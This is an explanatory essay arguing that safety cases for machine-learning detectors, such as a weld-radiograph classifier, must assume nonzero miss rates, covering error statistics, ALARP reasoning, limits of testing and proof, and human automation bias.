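# Why a safety case must assume that a machine-learning detector makes mistakes

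## What are a detector's errors, and what is a safety case?

A machine-learning detector is a program that has learned from labelled examples to report whether an input contains something of concern, such as a crack in a weld, a gun in a bag, a tumour in a scan or a pedestrian in the road. It is a kind of classifier, a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. When a company relies on a detector where a mistake could injure someone, its safety case has to cover the detector and therefore needs a figure for how often the detector is wrong. Setting that figure to zero undermines later steps in the argument, as counting one real detector's mistakes will show.

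### From a radiograph to a decision

Flaws in the welds of pipelines, bridges and pressure vessels can grow into breaks, so inspectors X-ray the welds and study the images (radiographs), which can take minutes per image. In *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?*, Di Francesco, Forrest and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to read these radiographs.

The network takes a grid of brightness values, puts them on a common scale and passes them through layers of filters that pick up both coarse and subtle patterns. It then estimates the probability that the image belongs in each of four categories: no anomaly, cracking, porosity (small gas pockets in the metal) and lack of penetration (weld metal that does not reach all the way through the joint). These four estimates are the network's scores.

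A plain yes-or-no detector makes its decision by comparing a threshold with the estimated probability that the weld has any defect, which is one minus the "no anomaly" score. It raises an alarm if the probability is at or above the threshold and passes the weld otherwise. For example, a weld with a probability of 0.30 goes into service if the threshold is 0.5 but goes to an inspector if the threshold is 0.2, even though the image and the network are the same.

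Di Francesco and colleagues tested their network on 246 radiographs whose true condition they knew. If any of the three defect categories counts as an alarm, the results fall into four groups.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defect present | 160 (correct alarms) | 9 (misses) | 169 |
| No defect | 5 (false alarms) | 72 (correct clearances) | 77 |
| Total | 165 | 81 | 246 |

Four quantities come straight out of this table:

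- The **miss rate** is the share of real defects that the detector fails to report: 9 of 169, or 5.3%. One minus the miss rate is the probability of detection, here 94.7%, which is the figure industrial inspectors usually quote.
- The **false-alarm rate** is the share of sound welds that set off an alarm: 5 of 77, or 6.5%.
- **Prevalence** is the share of all inputs in which a defect is really there: 169 of 246, or 68.7%.
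- **Accuracy** is the share of all answers that are right: 232 of 246, or 94.3%.

Nine of the 81 welds that the detector passed were defective. This 11% shows how far to trust a pass, and it changes with the prevalence of defects even when the detector stays the same. It is easy to confuse with the miss rate, which is the share of defective welds that the detector passed.

An overall miss rate also doesn't show how misses vary by type of defect. The network missed seven of the 45 images with porosity, almost one in six. The other two misses were among the 64 images with cracks, and it missed none of the 60 with lack of penetration.

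### Why accuracy says little about safety

More than two thirds of those test images showed a defect, but defects are much rarer in real production. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which regulates Britain's nuclear sites, has held workshops with companies that want to use detectors of this kind, and ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) notes that careful manufacturing leaves few defects to train a model on. Suppose that one weld in a hundred is defective, and that the miss rate and false-alarm rate stay the same. Among 10,000 welds, the detector would then miss about 5 of the 100 defects and raise about 643 false alarms, for an accuracy of 93.5%. A system that never raised an alarm would find none of the defects, yet its accuracy would be 99%, because it would be wrong only about the 100 defective welds.

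The rarer the danger, the sillier this gets. The US Transportation Security Administration, in figures that TSA (2025) published for the previous year, found 6,678 firearms while screening more than 904 million people, or 7.4 per million. A box with no electronics in it, standing at every checkpoint and never sounding, would have been right about more than 99.999% of those people. Its miss rate would have been 100%. (The count covers only guns that officers found, but the true number would have to be about 135 times higher before the empty box dropped to 99.9%.)

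A detector can be 99.9% accurate and still be useless, so a safety argument needs its miss rate and false-alarm rate separately, along with how common its target is where the detector will be used.

### Moving the threshold

Lowering a detector's threshold turns some passes into alarms and never the reverse, so misses can only fall and false alarms can only rise. Raising the threshold does the opposite. With the threshold at zero, all 246 radiographs set off an alarm, which gives no misses and 77 false alarms. With the threshold above one, none of them do, which gives 169 misses and no false alarms. Every useful setting lies between these extremes, but no setting separates all the defects from all the sound welds, because some faint defects score lower than some sound welds with a harmless blemish.

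The chosen setting is called the operating point. ONR treats this choice as part of writing the system's requirements, because it trades efficiency against safety. False alarms create extra work, and misses leave a danger that something other than the detector must handle.

How low the threshold should be depends on what each mistake costs. Di Francesco and colleagues put the cost of a human reading of one radiograph at £350 and the cost of repairing a weld with lack of penetration at £3,000. Leaving the weld unrepaired leads to a failure, whose cost they model as a mixture of frequent small leaks and rarer ruptures, averaging about £97,500. Suppose an alarm sends the image to an inspector who never errs, and let *p* be the probability that the weld has this defect. Raising the alarm costs 350 + 3,000*p* on average and passing the weld costs 97,500*p*, so the alarm is worth raising whenever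 *p* exceeds 350/94,500, or about 0.4%.

That threshold is far below the 0.5 that a programmer might pick by default, so the detector flags welds even when a defect is very unlikely. The calculation also relies on the generous assumption that the scores are true probabilities. Even then, the detector misses some defects, because it passes welds with a 0.3% chance of being defective, and about three in every thousand of those will be bad. The only threshold that guarantees no misses is one that sends every image to the inspector, which makes the detector useless.

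### Claims, arguments and evidence

Some misses will therefore happen, and whether they hurt anyone depends on what surrounds the detector, so a safety case must cover the whole system. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a machine-learning component's safety from its performance or reliability, because safety depends on the component's role, its environment and the hazards present. The paper gives the example of a road-sign detector. If the detector misses a stop sign, the car may enter a junction at speed. If it reads a sign correctly but gets the location wrong, so that a motorway exit sign seems to apply to the main carriageway, the car may brake hard in fast traffic.

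Making a component more reliable does not always make the system safer. The textbook chapter *Safety* gives an example from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson. A tank of flammable gas with thicker walls bursts less often, but when it does burst, the pressure is higher and the explosion is worse. Adding a release valve improves safety more, even if the tank has thinner walls.

ONR's *Safety cases*, the regulator's guide for its inspectors, asks for claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is a statement about safety that somebody could dispute. Evidence is material that bears on the claim, such as test results, inspection records and calculations. An argument is the reasoning that gets from the evidence to the claim. It usually needs the most scrutiny, because test results can be true and still not support the claim.

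For a 2023 trial described in ONR and the Environment Agency's *Regulators’ Pioneer Fund (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology)*, the consultancy Adelard drew up a mock safety case for nuclear systems containing AI. The top claim was that the system is acceptably safe, secure and environmentally sound. Nobody can test that directly, so Adelard replaced it with the checkable claim that the system meets a list of requirements. The case must therefore also show that meeting those requirements implies safety. Adelard then split the new claim into two, that the system meets the requirements at the start and that it will meet them in the future. Each of those is split further until the resulting claims can be settled by evidence.

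In a weld-inspection case, a bottom-level claim might be that the detector finds at least 90% of cracks in radiographs from this site. The table of 246 results is the right sort of evidence for this claim, provided that the site's steel, X-ray equipment and defects resemble those in the test, and the case includes that condition. The conclusion of the 2023 trial was that anyone moving an AI system to a new operation should assume that the existing training data is no longer adequate.

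### Where safety cases come from, and who reads them

Safety cases developed in British heavy industry, largely in response to disasters. Risktec's *Regulatory reform* traces the concept to the nuclear industry and the Nuclear Installations Act of 1965, and credits its wider adoption to the chemical accidents at Flixborough in England in 1974 and Seveso in Italy in 1976. Stroud (2026) instead dates the concept to Lord Cullen's inquiry into Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform whose destruction on 6 July 1988 killed 167 people. The inquiry made 106 recommendations. The first, according to *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* (Thompson and Taylor, 2018), was that operators should have to submit a safety case to the regulator for each installation. Regulations making this a legal duty offshore came into force on 31 May 1993, according to Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE).

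In the nuclear industry, the company with the legal duty to keep the site safe (the dutyholder) owns the safety case and is supposed to be its main reader. ONR wants the people who will use a case to help prepare it, so that it matches how the plant really runs. The company's own independent reviewers may check the case, and ONR's inspectors assess it when deciding whether work may go ahead. Licence Condition 23, a standard condition of every nuclear site licence, requires an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety.

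Sujan et al. (2016) report the criticism that poor safety cases had contributed to accidents by turning safety into box-ticking. Charles Haddon-Cave made this criticism most prominently in his 2009 review of the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft. In its guide, ONR devotes an appendix to that accident and tells inspectors to look for a balanced account that identifies significant optimism, uncertainty and weakness. Assuming that a detector has an error rate of zero would be extremely optimistic.

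### ALARP, residual risk and defence in depth

British law requires companies to reduce risk to a level "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). This test rests on the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 and a 1949 court case, *Edwards v National Coal Board*. ONR's *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP* explains that a company must ask what more it could do to reduce the risk, and then why it should not do it. The company may reject a measure only if the sacrifice in money, time or trouble would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk, not merely greater than it. Whether the company can afford the measure is irrelevant.

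Di Francesco and colleagues use a looser rule in their worked example, counting the risk as ALARP once further testing of the network would cost more than it saves. They put that limit at £5,107 for a batch of 100 radiographs showing lack of penetration. A regulator applying the gross-disproportion test could reasonably ask for more testing than this rule requires.

Residual risk is the risk that remains after all reasonably practicable measures. A detector contributes to it through its residual error rate, the rate of mistakes that remains after development and testing. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) states that "perception systems built with ML will never be perfect" and that designers have to allow for this.

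The usual way to allow for it is defence in depth, which means several independent safeguards, all of which must fail before harm follows. Any safeguard that can still prevent harm after the detector has made a mistake is a backup measure. Suppose a second check follows the weld detector and catches nine in ten of the defects that get past it. Of 10,000 defective welds the detector misses about 530, and the second check lets through about 53. (The multiplication works only if the two do not tend to fail on the same welds.)

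If the safety case sets the detector's error rate to zero instead of 5.3%, the second check has nothing left to catch. In the calculation it prevents no harm, so any cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit, and the ALARP test gives the company a reason to remove it. Every later safeguard meant to deal with a miss also appears unnecessary, whatever it would do in a real plant.

In the weld example, a small miss rate is enough to make a human reader the cheaper choice. The network missed none of its 60 images with lack of penetration. If its miss rate is taken to be zero, relying on it costs £3,000 per such weld, the price of the repair, and using a human reader costs £3,350. Di Francesco and colleagues instead used a statistical model that treats 60 good results as limited evidence and leaves a 1-in-64 chance of passing such a weld as sound. This raises the average cost of relying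 on the network to about £4,502, over £1,100 more than with a human reader. The exact difference deserves little weight, because the 1 in 64 comes entirely from the model's starting assumptions and the comparison assumes a human who never errs. But any miss rate above about 0.4% would also make the human reader cheaper, and 60 images are far too few to rule that out.

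## Can a machine-learning detector be perfect, or be shown to be?

Learned detectors make mistakes for several reasons that more training does not remove, and no practical test can prove that a detector makes none. A network that found all 60 welds with lack of penetration may never miss that defect, as its manufacturer could argue, but the result does not prove it.

### Why detectors make mistakes

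Some mistakes are unavoidable once the X-ray machine has taken the picture. Suppose a certain faint smudge appears on many radiographs, and 30% of the welds behind it have a defect while the other 70% have a harmless blemish. A detector that passes the smudge misses all of those defects, and one that raises an alarm is wrong about all the sound welds. More training does not help, because the picture lacks the information needed to tell the two apart. A second X-ray from another angle might provide it. The National Academies call this kind of uncertainty aleatoric. It also affects cars, whose cameras cannot see behind another vehicle and give ambiguous pictures of distant objects in fog.

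Engineers normally check software against a specification, which states the correct output for each input, but no one can write down the right answer for every possible image. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which ONR commissioned, argues that if such a specification existed for a task like recognising objects, engineers could probably do the task without AI. In practice the written requirement is something like "find the people in this image", and the training examples have to supply the rest. The network then learns whatever separates those examples, which may not be what its makers intended. According to the National Academies, one system for telling bears from dogs relied on snow in the background to identify bears.

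Fixing such a mistake is harder than fixing an ordinary bug. Engineers have to change the data or the training, which alters the network's behaviour on every input and is likely to introduce new errors. Adelard concludes that eliminating all the errors is "effectively impossible".

The examples also contain mistakes. To prepare images for an object detector, a person draws a box around each object and names what is in it, and some boxes are missing, misplaced or wrongly named. The network learns wrong answers from these mistakes in the training data, and mistakes in the test data can hide its wrong answers. If the people who labelled the radiographs overlooked a hairline crack, a network that also overlooks it is marked correct.

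Detectors do worse on rare defects because training usually minimises the average error over all the examples. If a type of crack makes up one example in a thousand, missing every one adds only 0.1 percentage points to that average. The poor performance shows when the mix of examples changes. The National Academies say this often happens when a medical imaging system trained at a university hospital moves to a hospital with very different patients, such as military veterans.

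Other inputs are missing from the training data. In *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, Sahu and Carlan (2024) found that a stop-sign detector had a miss rate of 3.33% on a standard collection of German road signs, and 32.6% after they added artificial snow to the pictures. A monitor that flags unfamiliar inputs can catch some of these cases, but it makes mistakes too, partly because a network learns only the features it needs for its training task.

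### Hazards outside the question

A detector can also be right about its target but fail to report something worse in the same picture. The weld network, for example, has four categories, none of which covers a tool left inside the pipe.

*The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) tested whether general-purpose AI models, which can describe anything in words, avoid this problem. Shin combined eight descriptions of a lung nodule with eight dangerous findings, such as air trapped under pressure in the chest, to make 64 written radiology scenarios. Shin then gave each scenario to four language models from OpenAI and Anthropic with three different instructions.

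When told to report all clinically significant findings, the models reported the dangerous one almost every time. When asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o reported the dangerous finding in 8% of scenarios, GPT-4o mini in 9%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48% and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 53%. When told to report only the nodule, none of them ever mentioned anything else. In that last case they were simply following the instruction, but a nodule work-up is an ordinary request from a doctor. The models completed the work-up in 91% of cases, so a test that scored only the work-up would have rated them highly.

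Shin found the same pattern with pictures. After pasting a star or a faint disc onto chest images, Shin asked four models to count the ribs. The two OpenAI models never mentioned the added object, and the two Anthropic models mentioned the star about half the time. All four usually reported it when asked to describe everything they saw. (People do this too. In an earlier experiment that Shin cites, 83% of radiologists looking for nodules failed to report a gorilla pasted into the scan.)

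Larger models were not reliably better. On 24 of the written scenarios, GPT-5 never reported the dangerous finding under either narrow instruction, although only nine usable pairs of answers remained for the nodule work-up. Gemini 2.5 Pro reported it at most 9% of the time, while Claude Opus 4.8 reported it in 83% to 96% of cases. When Shin had a second model check GPT-4o mini's reports for omissions, it recovered the dangerous finding in all 24 scenarios, but it also raised a false alert in three of 24 scenarios that contained no such finding.

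These percentages do not carry over to a weld detector. The scenarios were short texts, language models judged the answers, and the models under test were following instructions rather than sorting images into fixed categories. A fixed-category detector always fails to report hazards outside its list, because it has no output for them. A miss rate for cracks therefore excludes every hazard outside that list.

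### What a test without misses shows

Suppose that a detector has an unknown miss rate *m* and that testers show it *n* real defects, chosen independently. It catches each one with probability 1 − *m*, and all of them with probability (1 − *m*)^*n*. The higher the miss rate, the less likely a clean result becomes. The 95% upper bound is the miss rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance of happening. Setting (1 − *m*)^*n* equal to 0.05 gives

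*m* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*),

which is close to 3/*n* for large *n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Real defects, all detected | 95% upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 29 | 9.8% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% (1 in 1,000) |
| 29,956 | 0.01% (1 in 10,000) |

Detecting 29 flaws out of 29 supports a claim of 90% detection at 95% confidence, a common target in weld inspection, but not much more. The detector missed none of the 60 images showing lack of penetration, but at the same confidence its miss rate could still be as high as 4.9%. Ruling out a miss rate of 0.37%, the level at which the human reader became cheaper, would take 808 images without a miss.

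A single miss raises the number of cases testers need to support a miss rate below 1 in 1,000 from 2,995 to about 4,740. If they retrain the network to fix that miss, they have to start counting again, because retraining produces a different network.

The number *n* counts real defects, not images. If one weld in a hundred is defective, collecting 2,995 defects means examining about 300,000 welds. American airport officers find 7.4 firearms per million people screened, so collecting 2,995 real cases at that rate would mean screening about 400 million passengers. Testers can make defective welds or plant guns in bags instead, but then they have to show that these artificial cases are as hard to spot as real ones.

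The 95% is not the probability that the miss rate lies below the bound. That probability depends on a starting opinion about the miss rate. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) shows that, for someone who starts with no opinion, the chance of another success after *n* successes in *n* trials is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), so no finite number of successes brings the chance of failure to zero. After sixty successes, the chance that the next trial fails is still 1 in 62. (The 1 in 64 in the weld example comes from the same reasoning with four possible answers instead of two.)

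### Testing on the cases that will really come

Both calculations assume that the test cases resemble the real ones and occur in the same proportions. Suppose the stop-sign detector is used in a region where snow is falling in 10% of the pictures, and its miss rate is still 3.33% without snow and 32.6% with it. Its overall miss rate is then 0.9 × 3.33% + 0.1 × 32.6%, or about 6.3%. A test without snow would give 3.33%, however many signs it included. The test cases must also be independent, because 29 radiographs of the same crack are much closer to one test case than to 29.

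Dong, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, turn this weighting into a general method. They estimate the probability that a classifier gets the next input wrong, where the next input comes from the "operational profile", the distribution of inputs that the classifier will meet in use. Their method divides all possible inputs into small cells and adds up

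λ = Σ Op_*i* × λ_*i*,

where Op_*i* is the chance that the next input falls in cell *i*, and λ_*i* is the share of inputs in that cell that the classifier gets wrong. The snow calculation is the same sum with two cells.

Each cell has to be small enough to have a single right answer. Dong and colleagues choose the size by measuring the distance between the closest examples with different labels. They use the density of the collected data to estimate how often inputs will fall in each cell, then feed the classifier random inputs from each cell and count its errors. Photographs have far too many cells for this, so the researchers compress each image to a few numbers to estimate these frequencies, and test only a sample of the cells.

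The weighting can raise or lower the error estimate. In a simple example with points on a square divided into 62,500 cells, the average error was 0.30% when every cell counted equally and 0.49% after weighting. The mistakes clustered along the border between the categories, where most of the points also fell. The weighted estimate was much lower than the unweighted one for a network that reads handwritten digits, but the two were closer for a standard collection of small photographs.

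In the example with points, the classifier got 1.8% of a separate test set wrong, yet the method's upper bound on its error rate was only 0.49%. Dong and colleagues take the low error within cells as a sign that the classifier is robust, meaning that small changes to an input rarely change its answer. But most cells contain no labelled data, and for those the method treats the classifier's own majority answer as correct. A cell in which the classifier is always wrong would then count as free of errors, which may explain part of the gap between the two figures. The researchers acknowledge that treating the majority answer as correct is a strong assumption if there are regions where the classifier performs very badly, and they list finding the right answers as an unsolved problem, along with learning the profile from sparse data. Weighting by use is sound, but this upper bound would need a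 lot of support before a safety case could rely on it.

Even a correct weighted rate describes only inputs that arrive by chance, and somebody trying to get a weapon past a scanner does not choose a bag at random. If a detector misses 1 case in 1,000, the miss rate is close to 100% for a person who can find one of those cases and repeat it. According to the National Academies, the best systems had not got much above 70% accuracy on a well-known benchmark of deliberately altered images. Training a network to resist such changes can also reduce its accuracy on unaltered images. When Dong and colleagues trained a network this way on the small photographs, the error on unaltered test images rose from 8.5% to 16.3%. A safety case that has to cover deliberate evasion therefore needs separate evidence for it.

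### Why a confidence score is not a probability of being right

A detector gives each answer a score, so a system can accept the answers with high scores and send only the others to a person. This works if the scores are calibrated, which means that 99% of the answers with a score of 0.99 are right. The National Academies note that engineers have to adjust a component's scores to achieve this, using data that resemble what the component will encounter in use. The adjustment requires fairly little data.

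Suppose the weld network's scores were perfectly calibrated on the test images, 68.7% of which showed a defect. A defect score of 0.90 would then mean odds of 9 to 1 that the weld is defective. Suppose a factory where only 1% of welds are defective then uses the same network, and that defective and sound welds look the same there as in the test images, so the network scores them the same way. Before anyone looks at the image, the odds of a defect are 1 to 99 in the factory, compared with 2.19 to 1 in the test images, which is lower by a factor of about 217. The odds for a weld with a score of 0.90 fall by the same factor, so its chance of being defective is about 4%. For a weld with a score of 0.30, the chance is about 0.2%.

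Images that fit none of the categories cause a different problem. The weld network's four scores always add up to one, so a radiograph of something entirely new can still get 0.99 for "no anomaly". The scores compare the available categories with each other but do not measure whether the network has learned anything about images of this sort. To estimate that, the National Academies recommend methods such as training several networks and checking how much their answers differ. Agreement is no guarantee, because networks trained on the same data can have the same gap in what they learned.

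### What testing can't reach

Engineers had worked out the limits of reliability testing long before learned detectors became common. Civil aircraft must have fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini considered an observer who starts with no opinion about a program's failure rate. After the program has run for *t*₀ hours without a failure, the observer should give it a probability of *t*₀/(*t* + *t*₀) of surviving another *t* hours. This is one half when *t* equals *t*₀, so the program must run for a billion hours without a failure before it has even odds of surviving a billion more.

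Finding and fixing faults brings diminishing returns, because the faults that show up most often get fixed first and the rest take longer and longer to find. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, the average time to the next failure rose 3.6-fold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the total testing time rose almost twelvefold. Evidence of a good development process helps only a little. After a thousand hours of testing, an assessor can claim a typical failure-free period of a million hours only if they essentially believed that figure before the test began.

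In another 1993 paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli made a similar case with even larger numbers. They considered a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour mission. On average, it would run for about ten billion hours before failing. Seeing one failure would take over a million years with one copy on test, and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

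Their calculation starts from the formula 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n* for the chance of at least one failure in *n* inputs, where *p* is the chance of failure on each. A camera that takes ten pictures a second gives a detector 36,000 inputs an hour. If one answer in a million were wrong, the chance of a wrong answer within the hour would be about 3.5%. (This treats the errors as independent. Successive pictures look alike, so real errors tend to come in runs.)

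Systems that receive inputs slowly in service are easier to test. Butler and Finelli calculate that a program that receives one input a month in service, but can process ten a second in testing, would need only 16 days of testing to meet the same standard. Weld inspection is closer to this case, because a computer can read years' worth of radiographs in an afternoon. But Butler and Finelli add that someone must also determine whether each answer is right. For welds, that means finding thousands of real defects and confirming each one, which is the expensive part.

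So testing can support a miss rate of 1 in 100, or 1 in 1,000 with a lot of effort, but not a rate of zero, or anything close to 1 in a billion for a detector that watches a road. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that part 7 of IEC 61508, the international standard for safety-related electronic systems, recognises that ultra-high reliability is hard to demonstrate by statistical testing.

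### The case for "possible perfection"

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, develop the argument that some components deserve a claim of perfection. The argument came from work on Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two systems that can each shut down the reactor. The primary system runs on about 100,000 lines of software, and nobody thought it plausible to claim that they were all correct. The target for this system was to fail on no more than one demand in 1,000. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, so its designers might plausibly have claimed that it had no design faults.

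"Perfect" here means that the component will never suffer a critical failure from a design fault, however long it runs. An assessor can't be certain of this but can give it a probability. Let *p*A be the chance that the complex system fails on a random demand, and let *p*B be the chance that the simple system is imperfect. For the reactor to keep running when it should shut down, both systems must fail on the same demand, and the simple one can fail only if it is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby prove that, for known values of *p*A and *p*B, the chance of joint failure is at most *p*A × *p*B. If *p*A is 1 in 1,000 and *p*B is 1 in 100, that chance is at most 1 in 100,000.

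Multiplying two ordinary failure rates would be wrong, because a demand that defeats one system is often a hard one that defeats the other too. The product works here because the simple system either has a fault or doesn't, and this stays the same from one demand to the next. A failure of the complex system on a particular demand therefore does not make a fault in the simple one any more likely. (In practice assessors are unsure of both numbers, and their doubts about the two may be connected, which takes up much of the rest of the paper.)

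This argument helps only with the equipment around a learned detector. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that the evidence for a small *p*B could include a formal specification of the critical properties, a proof that the software meets it, and a test record without failures. A crack detector has no such specification, and the weld network has already missed nine defects, so the probability that it is imperfect is 1. In *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues also limit the result to special cases in which one channel is simple enough to be possibly perfect. The detector can still serve as the complex channel, alongside a simple one such as a mechanical interlock, but the calculation then needs a realistic figure for *p*A.

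### How far proof has come for neural networks

Researchers can now prove some properties of neural networks, but usually narrower ones than correctness. A typical tool takes a network, one image and a small distance, and tries to prove that no change to the pixels within that distance would change the network's answer. The proof covers every such altered image, which no test could do, but it does not show that the original answer was right. Dong and colleagues point out that a classifier that answers "dog" to every picture is perfectly robust.

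Network size has also limited formal methods. Sahu and Carlan wrote in 2024 that these methods were feasible only for networks of a few thousand neurons, while networks for safety-critical functions usually have millions of neurons and parameters. In 2025 the National Academies agreed that the methods did not scale to large, deep networks. Developers compare their verification tools at a yearly competition. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that eight teams competed on 16 regular and 9 extended sets of problems. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe the next year's contest in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. It again compared the tools on speed and on how well they scale.

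Those limits on network size may well keep rising. But a tool that could handle any network would still need a precise statement to prove, and the National Academies say it is unclear how to specify formally that an image contains a car. Specifying that an image contains a crack poses the same problem. Littlewood and Strigini made a more general objection in 1993, that a proof applies to a formal description of a product and its surroundings, and that this description may not match the real world. A small network that reads a few sensor values and must keep its output within fixed limits is a much better candidate for proof than one that looks for cracks in photographs.

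For image detectors, proofs are more useful as evidence about the error rate. Dong and colleagues suggest using them within each cell of their method. If a tool proves that the network gives the correct label throughout 80% of a cell, testers can assume it is wrong throughout the remaining 20% and enter an error rate of 20% for that cell, provided inputs are spread evenly across it.

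## Why do people stop checking a detector that is usually right?

Companies often put a person behind a detector to catch what it misses. That person tends to check less as the detector gets better, though laziness has little to do with it. Other work takes up their attention, and they come to assume that no alarm means nothing is there. Real targets are so rare that people overlook them and lose their skill at finding them. Researchers call much of this automation complacency, which is reduced monitoring of an automated system by people who expect it to work, or automation bias, which is favoring the system's output, or lack of output, over other available evidence.

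The problem is older than machine learning. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, pointed out that a company installs an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check that it is working. If the computer decides faster than a person can and takes more into account, nobody can check its decisions as it makes them, and the operator can only judge whether they look acceptable. Bainbridge was thinking of control rooms and flight decks. Weld inspection is easier to check because a person can read the same radiograph from scratch, but this helps only if they do it.

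### Attention goes to other work

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported the first experiment to measure the effects of complacency. Forty volunteers completed four half-hour sessions of a flight simulation on a PC. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine looked for system malfunctions. The routine caught only some of the malfunctions, and the volunteers had to catch the rest. The routine's reliability stayed constant, either high or low, for some volunteers and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others.

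After about 20 minutes, people whose routine had constant reliability caught substantially fewer of its failures than people whose routine varied in reliability. The constant group included people whose routine was always poor, which suggests that people pay less attention to a predictable routine even when it doesn't perform especially well. But when monitoring was their only task, people caught the failures very efficiently, regardless of the routine's reliability.

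So the volunteers could monitor the system, but they stopped doing it well when they had something else to do. A company that tests its inspectors in a quiet room, where they have nothing to do except check the detector, will probably overestimate how well they check it during normal work.

Having no other task doesn't keep people attentive for a whole shift, though. Bainbridge cites vigilance studies from around 1950, which found that even highly motivated people cannot watch for more than about half an hour when very little happens on the display. Each of the 1993 sessions was only about that long, so the two results are compatible. In 2018, an Uber test car that mostly drove itself killed a pedestrian. The safety driver, whose job was to watch the car, had been looking at a phone before the crash.

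Bainbridge concluded that an automatic alarm has to watch for unlikely faults. But people will not monitor the alarm well either if it has worked acceptably for a long time, so they may not notice when it stops working. The traditional remedy is to make operators keep a written log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

### Silence becomes an answer

A detector that misses something gives no sign of it. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick studied what people do in that situation in an experiment published in 1999, which Skitka describes in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students used a joystick to follow a moving target while they watched a map and four gauges. Over eight trials, 100 events, such as a gauge moving into its red zone, required a button press. Half the students had an automatic aid that announced these events and recommended what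 to do, while the other half had only the map and the gauges.

The aid failed to announce six of the events. Students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these six (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). Skitka's discussion of the result implies 35% instead of 41%, which doesn't match those averages. Missing a problem because the aid failed to announce it is called an error of omission.

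On six other events the aid gave a wrong instruction, which the gauges or the map contradicted. Students followed the wrong instruction an average of 3.92 times out of six, and almost a quarter of them followed it every time. Skitka calls these actions errors of commission. The experimenters had told the students that the aid could be wrong and that the other instruments were always right, so any student who compared them knew which to believe.

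The students relied on the aid too much even though they underrated it. On average they guessed that it announced 81% of events, when the true figure was 94%. This suggests that stating a detector's error rate may not be enough to keep people checking. Their sense of responsibility may explain more, since the students who made more errors were also more likely to agree that the aid let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and the map. The correlation was 0.44 for omissions and 0.66 for commissions, although it comes from 39 students who answered the question afterwards.

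The students with the aid did better overall, with 88.7 correct responses out of 100 against 83.7 for those without it, because the aid was usually right. Taking it away would have led to more mistakes, although Aviation Today (2000) thought the experiment should cause alarm about cockpit design. But a safety case cannot assume that people will find the detector's misses as often as they find problems without a detector. That assumption would have understated these students' miss rate by a factor of about 13.

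Professionals have more at stake than students working for course credit, but the evidence that they do better is mixed. Mosier and colleagues had already found both kinds of error among pilots in a simulator, and later found that experienced pilots were more prone to errors of omission.

Radiologists are also vulnerable to wrong suggestions. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms, each with a suggestion that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had made 12 of the suggestions wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the right category for about 80% of the mammograms when the suggestion was right and for 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced group, the figures were 82% and 46%, so the drop was smaller but still large. These drops somewhat overstate the harm done by wrong suggestions,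 because the right suggestions presumably helped.

Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, argue against calling it complacency when people stop checking a detector, because that blames the operator and makes training look like the obvious cure. Their evidence came from breast screening, where software marked suspicious areas on a mammogram and the reader decided whether to recall the woman for more tests. Earlier studies had found the software helpful or harmless on average, but Alberdi and colleagues found that it reduced mistakes by some readers on some cases and increased mistakes by some readers on others. Even readers who said they mistrusted the software could make more mistakes with it.

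They suggest several ways in which the software could lead a reader to miss a cancer. If the software doesn't mark a tumour, the reader may search less of the image, or may search all of it and find the tumour but demand stronger evidence than before. A moderately suspicious patch that would once have been enough for a recall now also needs a mark. Telling this reader to look harder would not help, because they have already seen the patch. A reader may also decide to recall a woman and then change their mind on seeing no mark, although the screening procedure forbade this. False marks also take time to dismiss, which leaves less time for searching.

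Studies of current AI systems show a similar pattern. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with an AI agent that wrote the code. The code was correct, had a defect that made the automatic checks fail, or had a defect that passed them. People readily noticed the defects that made the checks fail. Despite being highly confident, they often missed the defects that passed, either because their own checks were too generic to reveal the problem or because they misread evidence of it.

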